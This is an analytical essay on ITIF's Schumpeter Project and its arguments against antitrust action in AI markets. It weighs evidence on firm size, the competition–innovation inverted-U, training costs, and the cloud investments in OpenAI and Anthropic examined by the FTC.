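# ITIF's Schumpeter Project and its case against antitrust action in AI markets

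## What is the Schumpeter Project, and why does it defend large firms?

The Schumpeter Project on Competition Policy is the antitrust programme of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, D.C. Antitrust, which most countries call competition law, prohibits cartels, abuse of monopoly power and mergers that harm competition. ITIF set up the Project in June 2021 to argue that antitrust enforcers focus too much on firms' size and prices and too little on innovation. Its staff have since filed comments with competition authorities in Britain, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere, mostly opposing new restrictions on large technology companies.

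Artificial intelligence falls within the Project's subject because a small number of very large firms supply much of what the industry needs. The industry's layers, together called the AI stack, are chips, cloud computing, models, and the applications people use. Training and running a model takes compute, or processing capacity, and some of the companies that own the most compute also build models or invest in the firms that do. Economists call it vertical integration when one firm owns several layers of a supply chain.

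ITIF's reasons for defending large firms predate the AI boom. They come from the economist Joseph Schumpeter and from *Big Is Beautiful*, a 2018 book by ITIF founder Robert Atkinson and the writer Michael Lind.

### What antitrust law forbids, and the quarrel over its purpose

The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025) sets out the main American prohibitions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing between competitors automatically and weigh most other agreements case by case. Section 2 forbids monopolisation. A plaintiff has to show that a firm holds monopoly power and that it excluded rivals by some means other than a superior product or business acumen, so a monopoly won by being better is lawful. Courts typically infer monopoly power from a market share of at least 60 percent and substantial barriers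 to entry. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.

American courts have read these words very differently over time. In the 1950s and 1960s they intervened often, partly to protect small businesses and limit concentrated power. From the 1970s they were influenced by the Chicago School, which held that markets tend to correct themselves and that many of the practices then illegal had harmless or even helpful explanations. Courts also came to accept the consumer welfare standard, which judges conduct by its effect on consumers through price, output, quality and innovation.

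The neo-Brandeisians want to abandon that standard. They take their name from Justice Louis Brandeis, who sat on the Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939, and they treat concentrated corporate power as a harm in itself. In her 2018 article *The New Brandeis Movement*, Lina Khan described the tradition behind Brandeis as aiming at "a democratic distribution of power and opportunity". Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies.

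ITIF calls the neo-Brandeisian and Chicago schools "two outmoded visions" and places the Project between them, though closer to Chicago. It says neo-Brandeisians want markets as fragmented as possible, while the Chicago School made a real improvement but still compares markets with a textbook ideal that has no room for innovation. This account leaves out the large group of "Post-Chicago" economists, who accept the consumer welfare standard but reject several Chicago claims about how markets work and want tougher enforcement. A critic of concentration in AI can share their views without being a neo-Brandeisian. Courts also already consider innovation. The Congressional Research Service lists reduced innovation among the harms that generally decide antitrust cases, so ITIF's complaint makes most sense as a claim that innovation gets too little weight. Discontent with the efficiency approach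 has also spread beyond the neo-Brandeisians. Mark Meador, a Republican commissioner at the FTC, dismissed the view of antitrust as a purely technical exercise in maximising efficiency, arguing that it has no foundation in the statutes or their history.

### Schumpeter's idea

Schumpeter used the term creative destruction for the process in which innovations displace established firms and products. He argued that the competition that matters comes from new technologies and new types of organisation, which threaten existing firms at "their foundation and their very lives" rather than just reducing their margins. ITIF calls this dynamic competition, meaning rivalry over time through new products and methods rather than over the price of existing products. In *Rethinking Antitrust*, a later ITIF report, Giorgio Castiglia (2025) argues that static models miss the innovation that decides long-term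 welfare because they focus mainly on prices and market shares.

*Principles of Dynamic Antitrust* (Portuese 2021), the report that launched ITIF's Project, turned the idea into a defence of market power. Under perfect competition, the price of a product falls to the cost of making one more unit, which leaves the seller nothing to spend on research. A firm with some market power can charge more and spend the surplus on new products. The threat that a rival will innovate first and take its customers keeps that power in check. Portuese accepts that consumers may have to put up with higher prices or lower output today in return for better or cheaper products later. This trade-off is hard to police because regulators would have to weigh a price they can see now against a product they can only forecast.

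Some of the supporting evidence is thin. Portuese observes that the poorest countries have many tiny firms and very little concentration, and concludes that more intense competition does not bring prosperity. But poor countries also lack the capital, courts and infrastructure that large firms need, so the tiny firms may be a result of poverty rather than its cause. More important, Schumpeter's theory defends market power only when it comes with creative destruction, so it gives no reason to protect a firm that uses its profits to keep newcomers out.

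### *Big Is Beautiful*

Atkinson and Lind had made the case for size three years earlier, relying more on evidence about firms than on theory. They argued mainly against the belief, common to both American parties, that small businesses create most of the country's jobs and innovations.

Much of that belief goes back to a 1979 study by David Birch, a researcher at MIT. He examined more than 5 million employment records from the data company Dun & Bradstreet and reported that businesses with fewer than 100 employees had created over 80 percent of jobs between 1969 and 1976. In *Debunking the Myth of Small Business Job Creation*, adapted from the book, Atkinson and Lind note that Birch later called this a "silly number" that anyone could change by choosing a different starting point or interval. When the economist Catherine Armington tried to replicate the work for 1976 to 1982, she found that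 small firms had created 56 percent of new jobs, much closer to their share of all jobs.

Armington's figure of 56 percent is more than half, which is hard to reconcile with a talking point in ITIF's *New Today* (2018), the press release for the book, that small business "is not responsible for most of the country's job creation". The figure supports a narrower claim, that small firms did not create jobs far out of proportion to the number of people they already employed.

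Atkinson and Lind make a stronger case about how long the jobs last. Only about a third of new businesses survive to their tenth year. Scott Shane, who studies entrepreneurship, found that it takes 43 start-ups to produce one company that employs anyone besides the founder after ten years, and that the survivor has nine employees on average. The typical small business owner is a plumber, a dentist or a shopkeeper rather than an inventor, and in a sample of businesses that opened in 1998, 81 percent of the founders did not want their companies to grow.

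The rest of the comparison relies largely on averages. Atkinson and Lind report that workers at large firms earned 54 percent more in 2015 than workers at companies with fewer than 100 people. They add that large firms are more productive and spend more on research and development. On research, they follow Schumpeter's reasoning that high profits paid for the famous corporate laboratories of past decades. In a 2018 interview with Chief Executive, *Is Bigger Just Better When It Comes To Business?*, Atkinson added exports, workplace safety, union membership and cybersecurity to the list.

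Atkinson said in that interview that large firms do well both because better organisations grow and because scale itself brings advantages. These explanations have different consequences for policy, which Atkinson did not spell out. If large firms do well only because good firms grow, merging two mediocre firms produces a large mediocre firm. Only the advantages of scale itself give a reason to let firms merge, and comparing averages cannot separate these advantages from the effect of good firms growing.

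According to ITIF's *Big Is Beautiful* page, technological start-ups are the only small firms that contribute to technological innovation, and their success "depends on scaling up". Atkinson and Lind exempt start-ups from their criticism of small firms because they value them as large firms at an early stage. They therefore welcome the long fall in the number of new American businesses, which they attribute to fewer "mom and pop" firms.

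They want "size-neutral" policy, meaning that government should tax, lend, buy and regulate without regard to how many people a firm employs. In the interview, Atkinson's examples of policies that favor small firms include an exemption from anti-discrimination law for employers with fewer than 15 workers, and Small Business Administration loans, including $760 million for dentists. Atkinson argued that no market failure explains why dentists need government loans. Under a size-neutral policy, public contracts would go to whoever offers the best deal.

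### What the reviewers objected to

The economist Ryan Decker (2019), reviewing Atkinson and Lind's *Big is Beautiful* under the same title, accepts that larger firms are on average more productive and that small firms do not deserve their reputation for creating jobs. But he objects that the book sorts firms by size when it should sort them by age. John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda showed in 2013 that size does not predict employment growth after controlling for a firm's age. Young firms create a disproportionate share of jobs, and most of them start small, so a policy that burdens small firms is likely to burden young ones too.

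Atkinson and Lind quote a 2010 study, apparently an early version of the same paper, and grant that age matters rather than size. They answer that most young firms soon fail and their jobs disappear. Decker thinks the failures may be worth accepting to get the next Microsoft or Google, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which entrant that will be. New industries often begin with a rush of entrants followed by a shake-out, which itself raises productivity. Decker found little more than one paragraph on this problem in the book.

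Decker also gives reasons why an established firm may innovate badly. Employees have less reason to pursue a new idea if they don't own a share of the result, and managers find the value of such work hard to measure. A firm may also dismiss a product that its existing customers consider inferior. Atkinson and Lind themselves give the example of ideas that Xerox developed and Apple brought to market. The decline in new businesses also extends beyond small shops. Since 2000, fewer high-tech firms have entered the market, and the most productive young firms have become less likely to grow.

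On policy, Decker finds the size-neutral label misleading. Atkinson and Lind propose subsidies to help big American corporations compete with other countries' state-backed champions, which favours large firms directly. Ending exemptions for small firms favours large ones indirectly, because much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. A rule that cost every firm $50,000 a year would equal 5 percent of revenue for a firm that takes in $1 million, but only 0.005 percent for one that takes in $1 billion. Applying the same rule to every firm is therefore not neutral in practice. This does not justify every exemption (few people would defend the one on discrimination), but somebody has to choose which firms will bear the greater burden.

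Atkinson and Lind deny that rising concentration is a problem because, they argue, it has not raised large firms' rates of profit. A few pages later they praise large firms for using higher profit margins to fund innovation. Decker says this kind of argument "pushes the boundaries of consistency", which is fair, because the two claims are barely compatible. Large firms may always have earned high margins, which greater concentration then left unchanged. But in that case greater concentration has brought no extra money for research, which was the best Schumpeterian reason for welcoming it.

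Decker does not side with the anti-monopoly movement either. The best-known estimate at the time, by Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, was that the markup of price over marginal cost had tripled in recent decades. But markups had risen most in the sectors where concentration had risen least, which makes it hard to attribute the rise in markups to concentration. However, a study of American manufacturing mergers between 1997 and 2007 found higher prices and no gain in productivity.

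Stacy Mitchell was far harsher in Washington Monthly's *The Truth About Big Business* (2018). Mitchell wrote that the 54 percent wage gap rests on data about establishments, or single workplaces, rather than firms. A branch of the Gap or Dollar General with 20 low-paid staff therefore counts as a small business. With data about firms, large firms still pay more on average, but the gap is much narrower, and it disappears for workers in the bottom half of the income distribution. If Mitchell is right about the data, the error badly damages the chapter on wages, since it counts low-paid employees of big chains as small-business employees.

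Mitchell's other main charge is that Atkinson and Lind misstate their opponents' position, portraying them in the book as offering only a return to farming and shopkeeping. Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, one of those opponents, proposed public-interest regulation for networks, a few competing firms and strong unions where production needs scale, and decentralisation in banking, retail and farming. Mitchell has a stake in the dispute, since she is co-executive director of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance and the book names her as part of the "cult of small business". The Lynn example still holds, and it also counts against ITIF's later claim that neo-Brandeisians always think more fragmentation is better. Atkinson and Lind (2018), in *Is Big Business Really That Bad?*, accept that many of the evils the reformers identify are real but reject their diagnosis.

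Neither author seems to have answered Decker or Mitchell directly. The closest to a reply on firm age is a remark by Atkinson in the Chief Executive interview, published before Decker's review. He said "age-based industrial policy" would be acceptable, with a little help for a new company until it gets off the ground and neutrality afterwards. That concedes much of Decker's point in principle, but Atkinson did not explain how a government would help young firms while removing the exemptions most of them rely on.

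### The Project's people and money

ITIF changed its position on antitrust between the book and the Project. In the 2018 press release, it defended the law's "current focus on ensuring consumer welfare". When it launched the Project in June 2021, it called that focus too static and promised a framework that would move beyond it. The inaugural event took place on 15 June, the day Khan became chair of the FTC. Portuese's launch report made cartels and certain mergers between direct competitors the top priorities for enforcement, and called for restraint in policing the conduct of single firms.

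The project's stated mission, which was at first to make innovation "a central concern for antitrust enforcement, not a secondary consideration", has since shifted too. By December 2026, ITIF's *Schumpeter Project on Competition Policy* page gave that central place to "boosting firm dynamic capabilities" and included global competitiveness among the aims. The newer wording focuses on strengthening firms, which can happen without innovation.

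Portuese led the Project first, and Joseph Coniglio followed from September 2023 to September 2026. Coniglio's earlier work at two law firms included counselling large technology and financial companies, according to ITIF's *Joseph V. Coniglio* page. In November 2026, ITIF's *Antitrust* page listed two staff, Satya Marar as director and Jack Nicastro as policy analyst. The Project had listed four a year earlier.

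The project has a small staff, but its advisers include prominent academics. Among the advisers are Philippe Aghion, an economist known for work on the inverted-U, the finding that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases; Richard Gilbert, an emeritus professor at Berkeley; and Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC. David Teece of the consultancy Berkeley Research Group was listed as an adviser in 2025 but not in December 2026. In *Understanding Dynamic Competition*, Teece (2025) argues, much as ITIF does, that enforcers should count potential and unseen competitors as well as current ones. Advisers do not necessarily endorse particular filings.

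Much of ITIF's funding comes from companies affected by the policies it writes about. In mid-2026, its *Our Supporters* page listed Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Together, these firms are active in every layer of the AI stack. ITIF does not disclose how much each donor gave. The Smith Richardson Foundation, also on the list, helped pay for *Big Is Beautiful*. ITIF says its ethics code commits it to rigorous analysis and "editorial independence", but the trade publication Inside AI Policy called it a "Big-Tech Think Tank" in a July 2024 headline.

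The donor list shows that ITIF has a financial interest in staying on good terms with these firms, which is a reason to check what evidence it chooses and which subjects it leaves alone. The list cannot show that a claim is false. Mitchell's mistrust of the wage figure would be just as sound, or unsound, if ITIF had no corporate donors. The list also cannot show whether the money came before the opinion, since companies also give to people who already agree with them. A better test of ITIF's independence is what it writes when a start-up with a new product accuses one of those donors of shutting it out, because Schumpeter's theory may then favour the start-up.

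## Does scale drive AI innovation, or does it keep rivals out?

ITIF's defence of large firms in AI rests on four claims, which run through its filings and testimony of 2024 and 2025:

1. Chips, data centres and models cost a great deal of money before they earn any.
2. Large firms can afford that spending and can earn enough afterwards to recover it.
3. A few large firms competing with one another will innovate more than a crowd of small ones.
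4. New firms can still get the data, compute and talent they need.

High upfront costs normally make entry harder, so ITIF has to explain why they don't in AI. Its *Comments to the US Department of Justice Antitrust Division Regarding Promoting Competition* (July 2024) attributed concentration in chip hardware to fixed costs, which a firm pays no matter how little it sells. The same filing found "no evidence of significant entry barriers" in generative AI. These statements are compatible only if newcomers can easily raise the money, or if "barrier" means something narrower than a high cost, such as a cost that established firms never had to pay.

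### The inverted-U

ITIF relies on the inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation to argue that a few large rivals innovate more. Coniglio (2025) told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that industries moving "from many competitors to a few big firms" can innovate more, but that monopoly remains undesirable.

The best-known evidence comes from Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*. In their model, every industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. Suppose the firm in front earns 100 and the one behind earns nothing. If two level firms collude fully, they earn 50 each, so pulling ahead adds 50. If they compete fiercely, they earn nothing, so pulling ahead adds 100. Competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate, which the economists call the escape-competition effect. For a firm that has fallen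 behind, catching up earns 50 under collusion but nothing straight away under fierce competition. Competition therefore gives it less reason to innovate, which is called the Schumpeterian effect.

Competition also changes how many industries have evenly matched firms and how many have a leader and a laggard. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to try to pull ahead, so most industries stay even and more competition raises innovation. When it is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other is slow to catch up, so most industries have a laggard and more competition lowers innovation. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls.

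Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin after the cost of capital, so a score of 1 means perfect competition. Innovation peaked at a score of about 0.95, or a margin of roughly 5 percent, which was close to the median industry's score. Because innovation can itself affect competition, they also used changes in competition that came from policy, such as the Thatcher-era privatisations and the European single market, and found a curve of the same shape.

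Coniglio's reading goes further than the study's evidence. The model always has two firms and varies only how hard they compete. The data measure margins, which the economists chose over market shares because many British firms sold abroad. The study is evidence that some profit can be better for innovation than none, but it does not test whether a few big firms innovate more than many small ones.

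### Arrow's objection and the later tests

Kenneth Arrow had already given a reason to expect less innovation from monopolists. His 1962 paper, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what a monopolist and a competitive firm would gain from the same invention. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) explains the logic, which economists now call the replacement effect. If a monopolist earns 80 from its current product and would earn 100 from a better one, it gains only 20 by innovating, while a newcomer with no existing profits to lose gains the full 100.

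Richard Gilbert, now one of the Project's advisers, and David Newbery found an exception in 1982. If the newcomer gets a modest improvement first, it and the monopolist will have to share the market, and competition will shrink their combined profits. Suppose the monopolist would earn 100 alone, but each firm would earn 30 if they shared the market. The monopolist would lose 70 if the newcomer won, while the newcomer would gain only 30, so the monopolist will spend more to get the improvement first. This supports ITIF's view that established firms have strong reasons to innovate, but the reason in this case is to keep a rival out.

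The history of chatbots seems to fit Arrow's case better. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI, which had no search business to protect, released the first hugely popular chatbot. Google may have had other reasons to hold back, such as fear of embarrassing errors.

Evidence from firms partly supports both sides. Griffith and Van Reenen summarise their 1990s work with Richard Blundell, which found that British industries produced more innovations after becoming more open to imports or less concentrated. Within an industry, however, firms with larger market shares innovated more. A large firm can therefore innovate more than its rivals even if the industry as a whole would innovate more with less concentration.

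The evidence for the inverted-U is mixed. *Innovation and competition* (2012) reports a break in the original British data in the early 1980s. Competition and innovation rose together before the break and had no relationship afterwards, so there was no inverted-U in either period. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers and suggested that British rivals were closer to one another in technology, which would strengthen the escape-competition effect in Britain. But Cincera, Ince and Santos (2019) found an inverted-U among the world's largest corporate spenders on research between 2007 and 2016.

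The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalyzed the original data in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”* (2025), after two of the 2005 study's authors won the Nobel prize. He replaced the original curve with one that could rise and then flatten out, and still found a rise followed by a fall. The result held only because the model gave every industry a curve of the same shape. He also doubted that profit margins are a good measure of competition, or that patents are a good measure of innovation.

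That assumption of a common shape matters a great deal for AI, because nobody can use a peak estimated from British textiles, steel and furniture to find the best level of competition for language models. The score is also hard to interpret in a young industry. A start-up that spends more than it earns has a negative margin and therefore a score above 1, which would mean more competition than under perfect competition.

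The reasoning behind the curve is more useful, and it suggests different answers for different layers of the AI stack. Leading model developers are close rivals. In March 2024, ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission’s Directorate General for Competition on Virtual Worlds* described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as competing to increase how much text a model can take in at once. The escape-competition effect should be strong among these firms, which is a reason to keep their rivalry fierce. In AI chips, Nvidia is well ahead, so the profits its followers can expect from catching up matter more. The economic model fits badly even there, because leaders in it never innovate and Nvidia does.

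### The 4 percent figure

Coniglio also told the subcommittee that only 4 percent of US industries are highly concentrated. The figure comes from Atkinson and Lage de Sousa's *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown* (2021). The Census Bureau sorts businesses into narrow industries and publishes the four largest firms' share of sales in each. Atkinson and Lage de Sousa called an industry highly concentrated if that share was at least 80 percent, and 35 of 851 industries met that threshold in 2017. That year, the average four-firm share was 35.3 percent, up one percentage point from 2002. ITIF's *Still Insignificant* (2025) repeated the analysis with 2022 data and found 42 of 889 industries, or 4.7 percent, to be highly concentrated.

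The share of industries counted as highly concentrated depends heavily on the cut-off. American Action Forum's *Are Monopolies Really a Growing Feature of the U.S. Economy* used a cut-off of 70 percent and classed 9 percent of industries as highly concentrated in 2002, and slightly fewer in 2017. ITIF's claim that concentration has barely changed still holds at this lower cut-off, but its claim that high concentration is very rare is weaker.

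A four-firm share can also fail to reveal a dominant firm. If one firm has 70 percent of sales and the next three have 3 percent each, the total is 79 percent and the industry falls just below ITIF's threshold.

ITIF acknowledges that census industries are not markets in the antitrust sense and that economy-wide figures cannot replace a study of a particular industry. These limits matter especially for AI, because the latest census data are from 2022 and ChatGPT was released only in November of that year. Of the 135 industries ITIF classes as advanced technology, eight were highly concentrated in 2022. One was web search portals and other information services, where the four largest firms' share had risen by more than 35 percentage points in five years. Part of the increase may come from new industry codes, because the 2017 category also included internet publishing.

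ITIF replies that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have probably begun to take business from search engines since then. That is plausible and would be a good example of creative destruction, but it is evidence from the AI market itself, and the 4 percent figure doesn't strengthen it.

### Data and talent

ITIF's March 2024 submission to the Commission gives its fullest account of how new AI firms get the resources they need. For data, it lists the public internet, government and open-source collections, licensed material and synthetic data (computer-generated text or images). It points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral built leading models without the user data that Meta and X hold. On talent, it cites Mistral, a French start-up that had fewer than 50 employees.

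Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori (2024) drew less reassuring conclusions from the same consultation in *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*. Their policy brief draws on about 120 replies about generative AI, interviews and the Commission's own investigations, but it does not state the Commission's official position. They concluded that synthetic data cannot fully replace good real data, and that licences from publishers are expensive enough to be a significant barrier for start-ups without funding from a large platform.

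ITIF's examples show that a developer doesn't need a social network's data. But they are weaker evidence of what a newcomer would face today, because early developers collected much of their material before publishers began to demand payment. Civil society groups described this to the Commission as a kind of first-mover advantage.

Mistral's small team likewise shows that a developer may need few people, but not that those people are easy to hire. Kowalski and colleagues heard from firms that could not match the pay at large American companies. They also found that contracts barring engineers from moving to a competitor were not widespread, and described the market for AI talent as dynamic. Of the inputs ITIF discusses, talent seems the least likely to keep newcomers out for long, since a skilled engineer can leave and start a company.

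### What did GPT-4 cost to train?

Compute is the harder case. To argue that it is affordable, ITIF estimated the cost of training GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models. It said training took 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips about 2,300 hours, and that such chips were available for "less than a dollar per hour". It concluded that training would have cost under $50 million.

Running 25,000 chips for 2,300 hours takes 57.5 million chip-hours. That would cost $57.5 million at $1 per chip-hour and $115 million at $2. The total is below $50 million only if the price is below about 87 cents. ITIF's source for the price is a Google Cloud post from March 2021. A developer also needs all the chips at once for more than three months, and the cheapest advertised rate for one chip may not be available at that scale.

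The estimate covers a single successful training run. It leaves out:

- experiments and failed runs before it
- the researchers' pay
- buying, cleaning and labelling data
- further training to make the model follow instructions
- the computing needed to answer customers' questions

The last of these sets AI apart from earlier digital businesses. A search engine or social network can serve one more user at almost no cost, but Kowalski and colleagues stress that each answer from a large model is expensive, which favours well-funded firms. They also report prices of $30,000 to $40,000 for an H100, the successor to the A100. Buying 25,000 of them would have cost $750 million to $1 billion, although the owner could use them for more than one model.

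ITIF conceded that few people could pay such a bill themselves, but denied that it would keep out "a firm competing in this sector". A firm competing in the sector has already entered it, so this doesn't show that the cost wouldn't keep new firms out. ITIF's conclusion could still be right, because investors were putting billions of dollars into AI start-ups by 2024, and a well-regarded team could have raised $115 million, or several times that.

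### Chips, cloud and vertical integration

ITIF's evidence on chips has changed little. In March 2024 it said Nvidia faced "meaningful potential competition" from AMD and Intel, and pointed to the chips Google designs for itself. In April 2025 Coniglio accepted that Nvidia had an edge and said that Amazon and AMD were "poised to compete". Both phrases describe future competition. ITIF's better point is that Nvidia itself overtook Intel and Qualcomm, which had led earlier generations of computing. This shows that leaders can lose their position, but not how long Nvidia will keep its own.

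Chip shortages have eased at times. According to the Commission's September 2024 policy brief, the wait for an H100 fell from nearly 12 months at the end of 2023 to three to four months by the time the brief appeared. That supports ITIF's view that high demand draws in more supply, though the H100's price stayed high.

Coniglio cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the cloud company CoreWeave and Google's Willow chip as recent signs of a dynamic industry. DeepSeek is a good example of market entry. CoreWeave is a new competitor in cloud computing, but it rents out Nvidia's chips, so its growth adds to Nvidia's sales. Willow is an experimental quantum processor and does not compete with Nvidia's AI chips.

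Coniglio named IBM and Oracle as competitors to Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing, but naming competitors does not show how easily customers can switch between them. Kowalski and colleagues found that switching remained difficult because of discounts for committed spending, software licences and systems that work badly together. A developer who could choose from five suppliers at the start may have only one practical option two years later.

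Vertical integration makes that dependence more serious, because a cloud company may sell compute to developers whose models compete with its own. Civil society groups warned the Commission that such a company could raise a competitor's costs, limit its access or steer customers elsewhere. They conceded that some of these harms were still hypothetical but pointed to similar conduct by the same firms in older digital markets. ITIF answers that enforcers should wait for specific evidence of harm. It adds that integrated firms can cut costs and make their products work better together. It also argues that cloud companies earn money by hosting other firms' models. Amazon's service, for instance, offered models from Cohere, Meta and Mistral.

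Cloud companies have an incentive to host rivals' models, but it weakens as their own models become more valuable to them. So it matters whether a cloud company has its own model, and ITIF contradicted itself about whether Amazon was building one. In March 2024 it told the Commission that integration does not necessarily bring an advantage, since large firms choose different degrees of it, and gave the example of Amazon, which it said "is not building LLMs" (large language models). Two months later, ITIF's *Comments to the UK Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Amazon-Anthropic Partnership* (2024) cited Amazon's own Titan models and a reported project with 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The news report it cited for that project dates from November 2023, so the statement to the Commission was already out of date when ITIF made it.

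The correction removes one of ITIF's main examples of variety. The May filing also mentions that Amazon has its own AI chips, so Amazon, much like Google, is in chips, cloud and models.

### New entrants at the frontier

By December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. ITIF had named two of the three as successful newcomers in 2024, which is good evidence for its claim that established firms can face serious new competition. Mistral and Cohere, also on ITIF's list, had not kept up with the leaders.

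According to ITIF, Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic by May 2024, and Google had invested $2 billion. Investors were evidently willing to back a new developer on a large scale, so the cost of frontier AI had not kept every newcomer out of the market.

The combined $6 billion is 120 times ITIF's upper figure for the cost of training GPT-4. The comparison is loose, because an investment can pay for research, staff and later models as well as a single training run. But it indicates the resources a new competitor would have to match, and very few companies could raise that much without a leading model to show investors.

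Anthropic took that money from two large cloud companies it was challenging, so its success cannot show that a newcomer could reach the frontier without such a backer. DeepSeek comes closer to showing this, but the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were still some months behind the leaders in late 2026.

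## Do investments by large technology companies in AI developers harm competition?

By January 2025, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested more than $24 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers whose models compete with their own. The FTC examined these investments in a 6(b) study, which lets it compel firms to supply information without accusing them of a violation. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same deals and two others. ITIF opposed both inquiries, arguing that the partnerships strengthen competition by giving new developers money, computing power and customers.

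### What the companies agreed

The FTC technology staff's report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. All three investors sell cloud computing, and much of the money returns to them as payment for it. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud before Amazon raised its investment from $4 billion to $8 billion. It also committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, more than Google had invested.

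The staff call this circular spending. It reduces the investor's risk because the investor can still use the data centres it builds if the developer fails. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

The investors also benefited from the developers' success. Microsoft could reportedly collect up to $92 billion of OpenAI's profits, while Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Press reports described revenue-sharing in all three partnerships, including a share of what developers earned by selling access to their models directly.

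Some terms let investors influence the developer's business, or at least observe it. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one partnership required the developer to keep the models on its investor's cloud as good as the ones it sold directly, and did not let it release a new model through its own service before the investor's cloud had it.

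The FTC had to protect confidential information, so its report often says that "at least one" partnership contained a given term without naming the partnership. The report is therefore better evidence about this type of deal than about Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in particular.

### Inputs, switching and secrets

The staff's first concern was that a cloud company might limit rival developers' access to compute. In a hypothetical example, a cloud company earns 10 by serving a developer that competes with its partner. If it refuses, the partner gains the rival's customers and earns an extra 40. Refusing is more profitable if the cloud company is entitled to 30 percent of the partner's profits, which gives it 12, but not if it is entitled to 20 percent, which gives it 8. Voting rights don't affect this calculation, so non-voting shares don't remove the incentive.

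A cloud company that refuses to rent chips to its partner's rival achieves nothing if the rival can rent them elsewhere. But in a shortage, other clouds have few chips to spare, and the company loses little by refusing because another customer will rent the same chips. In 2023 one of the three cloud companies wrote that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed compute in short bursts. This shows that start-ups did not get the compute they needed, but not that the company held back capacity to help its partner. The staff did not know whether the problem had since eased.

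Their second concern was that developers would find it hard to switch clouds. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its software to Microsoft's cloud, and its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google offer the AI chips they design only through their own clouds, so a developer that builds its software around those chips can't switch clouds without also switching chips.

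The third concern was that cloud companies could learn AI developers' sensitive information. One cloud company described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one cloud company could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". This concern should matter a great deal under ITIF's own theory, because a developer has less reason to look for a better method if its largest competitor will learn it too.

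All five commissioners voted to release the report. In the FTC's announcement, Khan, then its chair, warned that such partnerships can tie developers to one supplier, keep essential inputs from start-ups and expose confidential information. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) objected to publishing the section on these three concerns. He argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and pointed out that the staff had said the effect on competition was outside their scope. He wrote that readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

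Ferguson was right that the section does not establish harm. But his objection does not apply to the rest of the report, including the "bridge" document and the plan to train on a partner's outputs, which appear in the earlier section on the partnerships' terms. He praised the report for adding "valuable insights" from company documents. He also wanted the FTC to ensure that large technology companies did not use control of AI innovators to weaken a competitive threat, so his dissent only partly supports ITIF.

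### ITIF's replies

ITIF (2024) responded the day the FTC announced the study, under the headline "The FTC's Inquiry Into AI Firms Undermines US Competitiveness". The inquiry did not stop the largest investors. Microsoft reportedly put another $750 million into OpenAI in October 2024, and Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic that November, before the FTC published its findings. The inquiry could still have deterred smaller deals that nobody announced.

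ITIF defended these investments more fully in its May 2024 filings to the CMA and its July 2024 submission to the US Justice Department. In the July submission, the Schumpeter Project and ITIF's Center for Data Innovation jointly argued that partnerships "do not in and of themselves harm competition". The FTC's staff never denied this, and said the effect would depend on the facts of each deal. The disagreement is therefore mostly about those facts, and ITIF relied on three of them.

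**The developers remain independent.** In its filing on Amazon and Anthropic, ITIF noted that Amazon had a minority stake and no director or observer on Anthropic's board, and that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could elect and remove board members. Nothing in the FTC report contradicts this account of Anthropic's formal governance. But a developer can control its own board and still depend on its investor for compute, owe it billions in future spending and show it confidential figures. ITIF also weakened its own point in July by listing among the benefits of partnership that firms "synchronize their strategies and innovations closely", since independent competitors would be expected to set their own strategies.

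ITIF argued that developers and customers can use other clouds. It correctly observed that Google's cloud offered Anthropic's models and that Amazon's offered models from several other developers. But Amazon and Google were both big investors in Anthropic, so the example shows only that Anthropic could work with both of its backers. The fact that customers could use Anthropic's models on either cloud also doesn't mean that Anthropic was free to take its own spending elsewhere. The FTC found that multiple partnerships restricted the developer's dealings with other cloud companies. ITIF's claim was wrong for OpenAI at the time, since Microsoft had been OpenAI's "exclusive cloud provider" since 2019. None of ITIF's filings on these partnerships mentions that.

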